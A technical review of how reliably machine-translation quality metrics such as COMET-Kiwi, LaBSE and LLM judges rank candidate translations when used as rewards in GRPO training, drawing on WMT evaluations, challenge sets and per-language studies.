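Fifty sentences are too few for this test, because an accuracy near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so 60% could easily be chance. The development part of FLORES-200 has about 997 sentences, and using all of them would reduce the margin to about 3 points. Scoring them takes little time, so the only substantial work is making the damaged versions.

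*Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) applies a similar idea to translations that people have rated. It divides WMT 2022 translations into 250 equal-sized groups by MQM score and reports a metric's accuracy along that scale instead of a single overall figure.

### Artificial and real errors

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues describe the four middle candidates only as "progressively degraded". They don't say whether they deleted words, shuffled them, replaced them or used a language model to rewrite the sentence. That makes the correlations hard to interpret, because metrics detect some errors much better than others.

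*ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) reports results on ACES, a test set that pairs correct translations with incorrect ones, sorted by type of error. COMET-Kiwi scores 0.83 for omissions and 0.36 for additions, on a scale from −1 (it never prefers the correct translation) to 1 (it always does). These scores mean that it prefers the correct translation in about 92% of omission pairs and 68% of addition pairs. A graded test that removes more and more words could therefore make COMET-Kiwi look much better than one that adds words.

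Artificial errors are probably easier for a metric to judge than real ones. Deleting or shuffling words tends to break the grammar, which a metric can detect without comparing the translation's meaning to the source. Current translation models more often produce a fluent sentence with one wrong word or a misread pronoun. The errors in a graded test may also accumulate. If version 4 contains all the errors of version 3 plus another one, it is clearly worse. Two samples from the same model usually have different errors, such as a wrong tense in one and a missing adjective in the other, so the metric has to weigh one error against the other. An artificial test can be made harder, for example by changing a single digit, but there is no sign that this one was.

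The nonsensical candidate is easy for a metric to detect, however it is made. For English to German, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues found that COMET-Kiwi gave a real system's translations an average score of 0.800. Fluent German sentences unrelated to the source scored 0.333, and the same sentences with their words shuffled scored 0.232. For English to Chinese, the three scores were 0.791, 0.341 and 0.325. Gaps this large must be very rare among ordinary candidates for one sentence.

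Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suggest measuring how much the reward varies within groups of the model's own samples, as a stronger test than using constructed candidates. This would be useful but not sufficient, because even a wide spread in scores could be noise. Checking whether the metric orders the candidates correctly requires a human ranking of the same candidates.

Another of their results makes the coarse test look more relevant to training. GRPO samples its candidates at a high temperature, which makes them much worse than the model's normal output. When the researchers sampled from the smaller model in the same way before training, its chrF++ fell from 47.64 to 30.03 for Basque and from 51.03 to 27.86 for Arabic. The groups in training therefore probably contain some quite bad translations, and a metric that detects only large differences can still steer the model away from those.

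### The Metric Score Landscape Challenge

Three researchers at the National Research Council Canada have built a graded test from real machine translations. They train translation models from scratch and save copies (checkpoints) during training. Early checkpoints produce repetitive nonsense, and later ones gradually become usable. All the checkpoints translate the same news texts, and the researchers add translations from the much better systems submitted to WMT that year. The test contains errors that translation models actually make, although checkpoints of one model may resemble each other more than separately trained systems would.

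In the 2023 edition, Lo and colleagues covered English to German, Chinese to English, and Hebrew and English in both directions. They chose checkpoints with BLEU scores from below 1 to between 20 and 30 and checked samples by hand. Several metrics that WMT had only tested on good systems did badly at the lower end:

- GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to find errors, gave nearly all segments from the weak systems its lowest possible score.
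- XCOMET's scores varied from segment to segment, but in much the same way for every weak system.
- MaTESe, which marks errors in the text, ranked some of the weak systems in reverse order.

Lo and colleagues also found "universal scores", values that a metric gives to many unrelated translations. In the English-to-German data, one recalibrated version of COMET gave one such value 210 times and another 206 times. Ordinary COMET gave no score more than seven times. Correlations on good systems had not revealed this, because the repeated values mostly went to translations from weak systems. Used as a reward, such a metric would often give several candidates the same advantage.

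*MSLC24* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2024) repeated the test for English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. XCOMET again gave all the weak systems very similar scores, and so did its reference-free version. Two versions of another metric, PrismRef, scored the worst English-to-German system above some better ones. Tan and Monz later used the challenge to compare English-to-German checkpoints between about 1 and 16 BLEU. They found that XCOMET and MetricX scores did not clearly separate the checkpoints, but scores from their own metric did. Their metric learns from pairs of translations instead of single ratings.

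The 2025 edition is the most relevant to the hybrid reward because it tests COMET-Kiwi. In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) scored six Japanese-to-Chinese checkpoints. COMET-Kiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT, a metric based on a language model's probabilities, all had some difficulty ranking the worst ones. UvA-MT scored the worst system, whose output was almost entirely unreadable, about as high as good WMT systems. The researchers warn that this could affect translation models trained with these metrics, especially early in training.

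This is consistent with COMET-Kiwi's −0.908 in the graded test. That test has only one nonsensical candidate, which the metric must rank below five readable ones, whereas the challenge has several systems that are bad to different degrees. The metrics also scored whole documents in 2025, and a metric trained mostly on shorter segments may do worse on those. NLLB-200 starts with reasonable translations in most languages, so the warning applies more to models that start with very poor output. None of the three editions reports results for LaBSE on its own.

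The order of the checkpoints is approximate. The researchers ranked them using BLEU and a quick look at samples, and in the 2024 English-to-German set, one system scored 9.24 BLEU while the one ranked just below it scored 9.64. A metric that swaps those two isn't necessarily wrong. That year, professional raters also scored the best checkpoint system for each language pair. In Japanese to Chinese, the checkpoints and the WMT systems together covered the whole range of quality, but in the other two pairs there may be a gap in the middle.

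The challenge also includes candidates wholly or partly in the wrong language, which the usual scale from good to nonsense leaves out. In 2024, the researchers gave the metrics a professional German translation and a Spanish one for each of ten English sentences that needed translating into German. COMET-Kiwi scored the Spanish higher in six of the ten cases. In 2025, with Chinese as the target, it scored a purely English text above a mixture of English and Chinese in 17 of 18 cases.

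Another small test used 20 English translations, each in two versions that differed only in British or American spelling. COMET-Kiwi scored the American version higher nine times, the British version higher nine times, and the two equally twice. Most readers would call all 20 pairs a tie, but GRPO would favour one version in 18 of them.

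## Testing whether a metric can rank near-equal translations

GRPO compares a dozen samples from one model, and many of them are much closer in quality than the reference translation and the nonsense text in a graded-quality test. If the reward metric ranks these close candidates incorrectly, training favours the worse ones.

COMET-Kiwi did poorly at ranking near-equal translations in WMT's 2026 evaluation, the most recent large test of metrics. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, reproduces the evaluation's results for ten metrics. Of these, the 2022 release of COMET-Kiwi agreed least with human raters, both on single segments and on whole systems. Large language models acting as judges agreed most with the raters.

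### Counting correctly ordered pairs

The most direct measure is within-group ranking accuracy, the share of candidate pairs for one source that the metric orders as people do. Yang and colleagues define it as

accuracy = Σ [ sign(rᵢ − rⱼ) = sign(qᵢ − qⱼ) ] / (K(K − 1)/2)

Here r is the metric's score, q is the human score, and the sum runs over all pairs of the K candidates (six pairs for K = 4, 66 for K = 12). The bracket is 1 if the two signs match and 0 otherwise. The sign of a tie is zero, so when the human scores are tied, the metric is right only if it also gives both candidates the same score.

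Here is an invented group with scores from a metric and from an LLM judge:

| Candidate | Human score | Metric | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90 | 0.88 | 95 |
| b | 90 | 0.87 | 95 |
| c | 75 | 0.71 | 95 |
| d | 60 | 0.74 | 80 |

The metric gets four of the six pairs right. It wrongly ranks d above c and separates a from b, which the raters tied. The judge also gets four right, but it wrongly ties c with each of the better candidates, a and b. Both have an accuracy of 67%.

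The metric and the judge would train a model differently, though. The metric's advantages are +1.05, +0.92, −1.19 and −0.79, so GRPO pushes the model away from c harder than from d, even though d is the worse translation. The judge's are +0.58 for a, b and c and −1.73 for d. That reinforces c as much as a, but it never rewards a worse translation more than a better one. Since the accuracy penalises a missed difference and an inversion equally, a test should also report how many pairs the metric inverts and how many it ties.

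### Agreement with human raters at WMT

From 2008 to 2016, WMT collected the kind of data this test needs by having raters rank five translations of each source from best to worst, according to *FiRE*. In 2026, raters again scored translations from 0 to 100, but with three on the screen at once, according to WMT's task description.

The 2026 results for single segments use a measure from DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don’t Sweat the Small Stuff*. For every two translations of the same source, it takes the difference between the metric's scores and the difference between the human scores. It then calculates the Pearson correlation between these differences over all sources. These are some of the averages over eight language directions:

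| Metric | Uses a reference | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET, largest version | yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| COMET-Kiwi, 2022 | no | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The two language models did much better without a reference than the metrics did with one. The best judge may not have to be a large commercial model. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' paper under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Model size matters for training because a reward has to score a very large number of candidates.

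Like GRPO, the segment-level measure ignores any constant added to the scores of all translations of a source. But it gives the most weight to pairs with large differences, whereas GRPO gives a group of near-equal candidates as much weight as any other group. A metric can therefore do well on this measure and still be unreliable at ranking near-equal candidates.

A year earlier, language models were good at ranking systems but not at ranking single translations. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report averages over 14 language pairs that had references:

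| Metric | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 (compares word meanings with a reference) | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| COMET-Kiwi, 2022 | 0.484 | 0.526 |
| Claude 4 | 0.352 | 0.833 |
| Sentinel that reads only the source | 0.193 | 0.509 |

The segment-level measure for 2025 was pairwise accuracy with tie calibration. It counts pairs the same way as within-group ranking accuracy, but treats score gaps smaller than a threshold as ties. The threshold is set separately for each metric to give the best agreement with the raters. In the invented group, a threshold just above 0.01 would turn a and b into a tie and raise the metric's accuracy from 67% to 83%.

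The sentinel in the last row of the table does not take the translation as input, so it gives all translations of a source the same score and can only be right where the raters also tied. The raters must therefore have tied about 19% of pairs. A metric that ordered translations at random, without ties, would get half of the remaining pairs right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. COMET-Kiwi's 0.484 is not far above that.

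Claude 4 scored 0.352, which is worse than random ordering would score, most likely because it gave many translations identical scores. Tie calibration can treat close scores as ties, but it can't separate equal scores, so the 0.352 is a poor guide to how often Claude 4 would reward the worse of two translations. Language models scored much higher in 2026, probably because the models had improved, but the new measure also penalises ties less, so the two years' scores aren't directly comparable.

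At system level, both years used soft pairwise accuracy. Ordinary pairwise accuracy checks whether the metric and the raters agree on which of two systems is better, even if the difference is tiny. The soft version compares how certain they are, using the p-value of a significance test:

credit for a pair of systems = 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

If the human scores give p = 0.03 and the metric gives p = 0.40, both favour the same system, but the metric gets only 0.63 of a point because its result is much less certain. Lavie and colleagues found that the two versions ranked metrics similarly in 2025, but the soft version separated them into 20 groups instead of 10.

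COMET-Kiwi's 0.526 was barely better than the sentinel's 0.509. Some of the translation systems had probably trained on similar metrics, but leaving those systems out raised COMET-Kiwi's figure only to 0.551. The organisers had also chosen difficult texts, with paragraphs instead of sentences and a wider range of languages than usual, so COMET-Kiwi may do better on simpler material. On this data, COMET-Kiwi had to score one system 0.048 higher than another before there was an 80% chance that raters would also find a significant difference. The corresponding gap was 0.017 for COMET-22 and 3.0 for BLEU.

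### A test built for GRPO

WMT's averages mix close and distant pairs from about 20 systems. Yang and colleagues built a test around small groups of translations, as part of their work on GRRM, the reward model that ranks all candidates together. GRRM has 7 billion parameters and writes a comparison before giving a ranking and scores. They trained it on about 18,800 groups of Chinese and English translations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had ranked, then used reinforcement learning to raise its ranking accuracy.

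For the test, Yang and colleagues took two to four system outputs per source from WMT's 2020 and 2022 data. Professional raters had given the 2020 translations overall scores, and the researchers describe the 2022 labels as MQM. They also built a challenge set from sentences with idioms, slang and specialist terms.

They compared GRRM with the largest COMET-Kiwi and with a Bradley-Terry model, which learns from pairs of translations to give the preferred one a higher score. They also tested language models that scored candidates either one at a time or all together. The means below are recalculated without the challenge set.

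| Scorer | Five human-rated sets | Their mean | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.9–43.8% | 39.1% | 44.7% |
| COMET-Kiwi, largest | 57.8–67.1% | 62.8% | 46.7% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 58.1–66.5% | 62.8% | 58.8% |
| GRRM | 57.6–66.4% | 62.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one at a time | 46.4–64.9% | 57.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, together | 62.6–71.2% | 66.4% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one at a time | 43.7–59.1% | 52.6% | 47.2% |
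| DeepSeek-R1, together | 62.0–69.2% | 64.9% | 81.8% |

Yang and colleagues report that GRRM has the highest average accuracy of the trained models, 64.4% compared with 60.2% for COMET-Kiwi. That lead comes entirely from the challenge set, since GRRM, COMET-Kiwi and the Bradley-Terry model are practically equal on the human-rated sets. GRRM reached 83.2% on groups labelled by Gemini, so it learned to match Gemini's judgements much better than people's.

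The human-rated sets are probably easier to rank than the groups in GRPO training. Randomly chosen outputs often had nearly the same human score, so Yang and colleagues required each group to include the best and worst outputs available for the source. These best-worst pairs make up 23% of all pairs with their mix of group sizes, or 37% of the result if each group counts equally. The outputs also came from different systems, which probably differ more than samples from one model do.

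On the other hand, even people don't order such pairs very reliably. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators each scored three translations of 217 Chinese or English sources. The annotators agreed with the final expert scores on 54.7% of pairs on average, and the best annotator on 61.3%. The experts derived the final scores from the annotators' scores, which should have made agreement easier. So 62.8% isn't necessarily a bad result for COMET-Kiwi, although the two tests use different translations and can't be compared directly.

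Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, tested the 2022 COMET-Kiwi on another set of close pairs, where the task is to pick the translation that human evaluators rated higher:

| Direction | COMET-Kiwi, 2022 | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
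| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |

Gehrmann writes that COMET-Kiwi outperforms the much larger language models when the output isn't English. That is true for Chinese and on average, but for German COMET-Kiwi is one point behind Aya Expanse. For translations into English, it is clearly worse than GPT-4o. A small specialised metric could therefore compete with general models from 2024, but the WMT26 results suggest that the newest general models are well ahead.

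### Why chance is below 50%

In the test by Yang and colleagues, random guessing gets fewer than half the pairs right because the test includes pairs that raters tied, and a random order without ties gets all of those wrong. If raters tie a share t of the pairs, the expected accuracy of such an order is (1 − t)/2. The random baseline for English to German is 35.9%, which implies that raters tied roughly a quarter of the pairs.

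COMET-Kiwi almost never gives two different translations exactly the same score, so it gets almost all the pairs that raters scored as tied wrong. This means its accuracy for English to German can't be much higher than 75%. It achieved 61.2%, which means it correctly ordered a little over 80% of the pairs where raters saw a difference. Tie calibration would remove part of this disadvantage, but Yang and colleagues didn't use it.

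The challenge set has no ties, so a random order should rank 50% of pairs correctly. The published random baseline is lower, at 44.7% (177 of 396 pairs), probably because the random scores included some ties. COMET-Kiwi ranked 185 pairs correctly, or 46.7%. This is slightly below 50%, the fairer comparison, but within the range of chance.

### When the human translation isn't better

To build the challenge set, Yang and colleagues sampled four translations of each source from a weaker model, kept the one with the highest BLEURT score, and paired it with an expert's translation. They assumed that the expert's was always better, and no one rated the translations.

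That assumption is doubtful in general. In the WMT25 evaluation, raters placed the human reference between 9th and 11th of 19 for English to Russian, and between 11th and 13th for English to Chinese. *LocQE* (2026), a study of quality estimation for software and product texts, however, compared English-to-German machine translations with versions that people had corrected. The corrected version won 61% of the time and the machine version 14%.

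If the challenge set were similar, some of Gemini's 88.9% would come from recognising which translation a person had written. The assumption is safer here than in those two cases, because the sentences are difficult and the competing model is weak. Wrong labels can't easily explain COMET-Kiwi's result, because randomly scattered errors would pull a good metric's accuracy towards 50%, but not below it. COMET-Kiwi probably can't judge these sentences, perhaps because a good translation of an idiom often shares little literal meaning with the source.

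### Scoring candidates together

Gemini's published average rises 13.9 points, from 56.2% when it scores candidates one at a time to 70.1% when it scores them together. Without the challenge set, the gain is still large, at 9.2 points.

Some of this gain comes from fewer ties. Yang and colleagues use the term "score saturation" for when a judge gives many candidates the highest possible score. When Gemini scored candidates one at a time, it gave the top score to between 28% and 64% of them, depending on the dataset. When it scored them together, the range was 22% to 40%. For DeepSeek-R1, the range fell from 19–47% to 3–13%. If 64% of candidates get the top score independently of one another, 41% of pairs are tied at the top. The real share is probably higher, because easy sentences tend to produce several good translations.

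Saturation also explains why COMET-Kiwi beat Gemini on the human-rated sets when both scored candidates separately. COMET-Kiwi's scores have many decimal places, so it ranks one translation above the other in every pair. This helps GRPO only if the small score differences reflect differences in quality.

Smaller metrics benefit from comparison too. In *COMET-poly*, Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave a COMET-style metric a second translation of the same source. Its Kendall correlation with human scores rose from 0.079 to 0.118 according to the abstract, or to 0.127 according to the results table. However, the correlation was calculated over translations of different sources, so the second translation may have helped the metric recognise difficult sentences rather than rank candidates for one sentence.

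In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post trained a metric that takes two translations and predicts which is better and by how much. It outperformed otherwise identical metrics that score one translation at a time, so comparing translations directly seems to help. But comparing every pair among 12 candidates takes 66 predictions instead of 12.

GRRM evaluates a whole group of translations at once, but it is slower than COMET-Kiwi because it writes out its reasoning. Yang and colleagues trained it on groups of at most four and warn that larger groups may reduce its accuracy.

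### What happened in training

Yang and colleagues also used several of these scorers as rewards for the same translation model. They then scored the resulting translations with gpt-oss-120b, an open language model that was also given the human reference. The last column shows the average across seven European languages.

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven languages |
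|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| COMET-Kiwi, smaller version | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Generative model, one at a time | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

GRRM scored highest in all three columns. BLEURT as a reward came close for the seven languages, with 82.0, but it needs reference translations. GRRM's score of 83.86 also appears in the paper's main results, where the judge was a different model, DeepSeek-R1. The two judges gave different scores for everything else, so one of the 83.86 figures may be a copying error.

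No people rated these translations. GRRM learned from Gemini's rankings, and language models may share preferences that readers don't have. When Yang and colleagues scored the same models with BLEURT, COMET-Kiwi was the better reward for translation between Chinese and English in both directions, and GRRM was better for the other languages.

They did check the result on the challenge sentences with two more judges. GPT-5.6 Luna preferred a variant of the GRRM-trained model to SeedX-PPO, a translation model of similar size, in 220 of 396 cases and preferred SeedX-PPO in 159. Most of that lead came from Chinese-to-English translation. The two models were almost level from English to Chinese.

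### Random and systematic ranking errors

A reward can improve a model even if it orders some pairs wrongly. If a metric gets 60% of pairs right and its errors are independent, correct updates outnumber wrong ones by 20 per 100 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. After 1,000 pairs, the average lead is 200 and the standard deviation is only about 31. The model has therefore almost certainly moved in the right direction, though it learns about a fifth as fast as it would with a perfect metric.

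The COMET-Kiwi result fits this argument, since a metric with mediocre ranking accuracy still produced clear gains according to the LLM judge. But averaging cancels errors only across different sentences and candidates. COMET-Kiwi gives the same translation the same score every time, so training on the same sentences again repeats its errors.

Noise also does less damage if groups with tiny score gaps have little influence. Yang and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation when they trained GRRM, and probably did the same for the translation models. Without this division, a group of near-equal candidates leads to a small update.

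More data doesn't help when a metric's errors are systematic. Suppose two hypothetical metrics both order 60% of pairs correctly. The first is right 60% of the time on every kind of sentence. The second is right 80% of the time on three quarters of the pairs but always wrong on the rest, which contain idioms, because it scores literal translations higher. Training with the first metric slowly improves all translations. Training with the second improves most translations faster, but makes translations of idioms worse the longer it continues.

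The Bradley-Terry model is a real example. For English to Chinese, it and the largest COMET-Kiwi had the same ranking accuracy, 66.49%. Yet training with COMET-Kiwi raised the judge's score by 7.7 points, while training with the Bradley-Terry model raised it by 0.2. Yang and colleagues found that the translation model trained with Bradley-Terry had often started to answer in English when the target was another language. The ranking test probably contained very few such translations, so it couldn't show that the reward model failed to penalise them. The comparison is imperfect because training used a smaller version of COMET-Kiwi than the ranking test did.

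Before training, a developer can look for systematic errors in the metric by having people compare pairs of the model's own samples. The developer then groups the pairs by how the two translations differ, for example in length, literalness or target language. Accuracy well below 50% for one kind of difference is a more serious warning than low overall accuracy. With 100 pairs of each kind, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the test can detect a strong bias but not a slight one.

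## Checking the metric in each language and type of text

An average over many languages can hide a failure in one. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues ran their graded-quality test in 13 target languages. COMET-Kiwi did well in most but was almost useless in Tibetan. The table sorts the languages by the correlation between COMET-Kiwi's score and the quality rank, where −1 is best.

| Target language | LaBSE | Hybrid | COMET-Kiwi | Type of grammar |
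|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | −0.888 | −0.940 | −0.950 | agglutinative |
| Swahili | −0.904 | −0.945 | −0.948 | agglutinative |
| Basque | −0.895 | −0.947 | −0.947 | agglutinative |
| Belarusian | −0.906 | −0.958 | −0.940 | fusional |
| Arabic | −0.923 | −0.964 | −0.937 | root-pattern |
| Polish | −0.887 | −0.949 | −0.932 | fusional |
| Bengali | −0.918 | −0.943 | −0.930 | fusional |
| Czech | −0.897 | −0.955 | −0.923 | fusional |
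| Simplified Chinese | −0.890 | −0.887 | −0.877 | isolating |
| Traditional Chinese | −0.892 | −0.885 | −0.866 | isolating |
| Japanese | −0.880 | −0.864 | −0.836 | agglutinative |
| Yoruba | −0.942 | −0.929 | −0.813 | isolating |
| Tibetan | −0.890 | −0.872 | −0.119 | agglutinative |

Agglutinative languages build words from chains of parts that each have one meaning, while fusional languages combine several meanings in one ending. Isolating languages have few endings. In a root-pattern language such as Arabic, the vowels change within a root of consonants.

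LaBSE's results hardly differ between languages. In the last five rows, it beats both COMET-Kiwi and the hybrid reward, so adding COMET-Kiwi made the reward slightly worse there. In Turkish and Swahili, COMET-Kiwi alone is best. The hybrid is clearly best in only five of the 13 languages.

Most of these differences are too small to matter. With 50 sentences per language, a correlation of −0.87 has a margin of error of at least 0.03, and a Pearson correlation also changes with the spacing of the scores. Only COMET-Kiwi's results for Tibetan and Yoruba clearly differ from the rest.

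In Tibetan, the hybrid still reaches a correlation of −0.872, although half of it comes from COMET-Kiwi, which can barely tell good translations from bad ones there. This is possible if COMET-Kiwi's Tibetan scores vary very little. If the two metrics' errors are independent, the three correlations imply that COMET-Kiwi's scores spread about a quarter as widely as LaBSE's. With equal spreads, the hybrid would have reached only about −0.68, so standardising both metrics before averaging them would make the Tibetan reward much worse. In Yoruba, the same calculation gives roughly equal spreads, so COMET-Kiwi's weaker scores have a real influence on the reward.

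### Possible reasons for the weak results

COMET-Kiwi's two lowest values are for Tibetan and Yoruba, the two languages missing from its encoder's pretraining text. LaBSE's encoder was trained on both, and LaBSE does about as well in Tibetan as in Polish and better in Yoruba than in any other language. Both metrics scored the same translations, so this is good evidence that the missing pretraining text caused COMET-Kiwi's low values.

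Missing coverage did far more damage in Tibetan than in Yoruba, probably because the encoder can process Yoruba's Latin letters but not the Tibetan script. This explanation is still a guess, because the comparison includes only one language of each kind.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues think that COMET-Kiwi is also weaker in Japanese and Chinese because its training data underrepresents them, but this is hard to believe. The encoder's pretraining text contains more than 40 times as much Japanese as Swahili, and the 2022 version of COMET-Kiwi learned from about 9,000 rated translations from English to Chinese. It probably had no ratings for Swahili or Basque, since the WMT campaigns that supplied most of its ratings did not cover these languages. Yet COMET-Kiwi does very well in both, so it can pass a coarse test in a language without having ratings for it.

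The hybrid's four lowest values are all in Chinese, Japanese and Tibetan, which don't put spaces between words. A program that damages translations word by word could produce faulty test versions of such text. However, LaBSE does about as well in Chinese as in Polish, so faulty test versions are unlikely to fully explain the low values.

Arabic gained little from training, which Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute partly to root-pattern morphology that COMET-Kiwi "cannot reliably score". Their own test doesn't support this. COMET-Kiwi's −0.937 in Arabic is better than its average of −0.908 with Tibetan excluded, and the hybrid does better in Arabic than in any other language. The test is coarse, so COMET-Kiwi might still miss small errors in Arabic word forms, but the paper contains no evidence that it does.

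Hebrew also builds words from roots and patterns, and human ratings are available for it. In *MTQE.en-he* (Rosenbaum, Siani and Kernerman, 2026), three experts scored 959 English-to-Hebrew translations by Google Translate. The correlation with the experts' average score was 0.483 for the 2022 version of COMET-Kiwi, 0.433 for TransQuest, another trained metric, and 0.427 for ChatGPT. Each expert correlated with the average of the other two at about 0.534. The comparison isn't exact, because the metric was measured against three experts and each expert against two. Still, COMET-Kiwi seems not much worse than a single expert, so root-pattern morphology is probably not a special obstacle for it.

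Thirteen languages are too few to support claims about language families or types of grammar. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues count nine families, but seven have only one language in the sample. They also list Bantu separately from Niger-Congo, the family it belongs to, and Slavic separately from Indo-Aryan, although both are Indo-European. The agglutinative group contains both COMET-Kiwi's best result and its worst. Arabic is the only root-pattern language, so the effect of its morphology can't be separated from the effects of its other features. The researchers acknowledge that their sample can't establish how linguistic properties relate to gains from training.

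### Low rater agreement or a bad metric

Human ratings are a harder test of a metric than artificially damaged translations, but when the correlation is low, the metric may be wrong or the ratings may be too noisy for any metric to predict. *IndicQE-APE* (Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues, 2026) provides the data to distinguish these causes in six Indian languages, combining ratings from earlier WMT tasks with new ones for Malayalam.

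The table shows Spearman correlations with the average human score for translations from English. Reliability estimates, from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in that average that is real rather than noise. Its square root is roughly the highest correlation a metric could reach.

| Target language | Reliability of ratings | Expected ceiling | COMET-Kiwi, 2022 | COMET-Kiwi 2023, middle size | GPT-5.5 |
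|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 0.435 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Tamil | 0.558 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Gujarati | 0.670 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Hindi | 0.787 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Malayalam | 0.976 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Telugu | 0.882 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Noisy ratings do not seem to be the main problem, because the metrics do best in Marathi, where the raters agree least, and all three do badly in Telugu even though the raters agree closely there. Across nine language pairs, including three into English, Kanojia and colleagues found no clear relation between the reliability of the ratings and the metrics' results (r = −0.16).

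In Marathi and Tamil, COMET-Kiwi exceeds the expected ceiling. This can happen because the reliability estimate counts every difference between raters as noise, including a rater's habit of scoring high or low. A low reliability estimate is therefore not enough reason to discard a set of ratings.

The 2023 version of COMET-Kiwi reaches 0.76 in Tamil but 0.31 in Telugu, and the similarities between the two languages rule out several explanations for the Telugu result. Both languages are in the encoder's pretraining text, and the 2023 version was also trained on ratings in both. Both are Dravidian languages with similarly complex word forms, and the encoder's vocabulary splits an average word into 2.43 pieces in each.

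A narrow range of quality probably explains part of COMET-Kiwi's low correlation for Telugu, since translations are harder to rank when they differ little. The Telugu scores have a standard deviation of 14.0 points, the smallest of the nine language pairs. But Hindi's is only slightly larger, at 14.7, and COMET-Kiwi's correlation for Hindi is 0.62. The benchmark also deliberately includes many difficult segments. On a broader sample, the correlation for Telugu rises to 0.395, still the lowest of the nine.

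The Telugu ratings may also be flawed. In the full data, the raters' scores for one translation have an average standard deviation of 2.2 points out of 100 in Telugu, compared with 11.5 in Hindi. Raters who work independently rarely agree that closely. In Malayalam, where the figure is 4.4, the raters agreed partly because they discussed discrepancies in weekly meetings and then rescored the affected segments. If something similar happened in Telugu, the three scores could largely reflect one shared opinion, and the reliability estimate would be high even if that opinion was often wrong. Kanojia and colleagues do not explain the Telugu result, and only a new set of independent ratings could settle the question.

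The two COMET-Kiwi columns also suggest that training on ratings in a language helps the metric in that language. From the 2022 to the 2023 version, the correlation rose in all five languages for which the later version had new ratings, and fell in Malayalam, which had none. Some of the rise may come from overlap between training and test data, because the benchmark reuses data from the WMT tasks that supplied COMET-Kiwi's training ratings.

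### Limits of these correlations

The benchmark contains only one translation per source sentence, so even 0.76 in Marathi doesn't prove that COMET-Kiwi can rank a dozen candidates for one Marathi sentence.

Results for translation into English are a poor guide to the opposite direction. The middle-sized COMET-Kiwi reached 0.86 for translation from Estonian, 0.79 from Nepali and 0.70 from Sinhala, averaging higher than its results for the six Indian target languages. GPT-5.5 shows a similar gap. No language was tested in both directions, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the direction and how much to the languages.

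The correlation also depends on how humans rate the translations. For 476 Hindi translations with both kinds of rating, the middle-sized COMET-Kiwi correlated at 0.460 with Direct Assessment scores and 0.342 with MQM scores. For xCOMET, the figures were 0.152 and 0.248. Each metric agreed better with the kind of rating it was mainly trained on. IndicMT Eval, an earlier study that Kanojia and colleagues mention, found only weak agreement between metrics and MQM-style ratings in five Indian languages.

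A developer can't replace this kind of test by comparing a metric's average scores in different languages. Of the nine systems that Kanojia and colleagues tested, the middle-sized COMET-Kiwi had the highest average correlation with human scores within languages, 0.671. But its average score for a language didn't predict the average human score (r = −0.21 over nine pairs, with a very wide margin of error). GRPO cancels such offsets between languages, but because of them, a developer can't tell whether a low average score reflects poor translations or a metric that scores that language too low.

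To judge claims about better metrics for a language, readers also need to check what input the metrics receive. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to score English-to-Malayalam translations. It reached a correlation of 0.571, compared with 0.474 for both the middle-sized COMET-Kiwi and DeepSeek-V3, a large general model. However, their model had access to human annotators' written remarks about errors in the translation it was scoring. Without these remarks, it reached only 0.241. In reinforcement learning, new candidates don't come with human remarks, so COMET-Kiwi would be a better reward than their model.

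### Fluency and low-resource languages at WMT25

A metric may agree with raters in a new language only because it recognises fluent text. Lavie and colleagues included a baseline at WMT25 that reads the translation but never the source, so it can't know whether the meaning is right. It still did slightly better than the 2022 version of COMET-Kiwi:

| Language pairs | Level | COMET-Kiwi | Translation-only baseline | GPT-4.1 |
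|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 pairs with references | segment | 0.484 | 0.494 | 0.489 |
| 14 pairs with references | system | 0.526 | 0.572 | 0.849 |
| English to Italian and Maasai | segment | 0.485 | 0.492 | 0.496 |
| English to Italian and Maasai | system | 0.517 | 0.593 | 0.725 |

COMET-Kiwi uses the source text, but this gave it no measurable advantage on these texts. GPT-4.1's lead in evaluating whole systems also holds for the two language pairs without reference translations.

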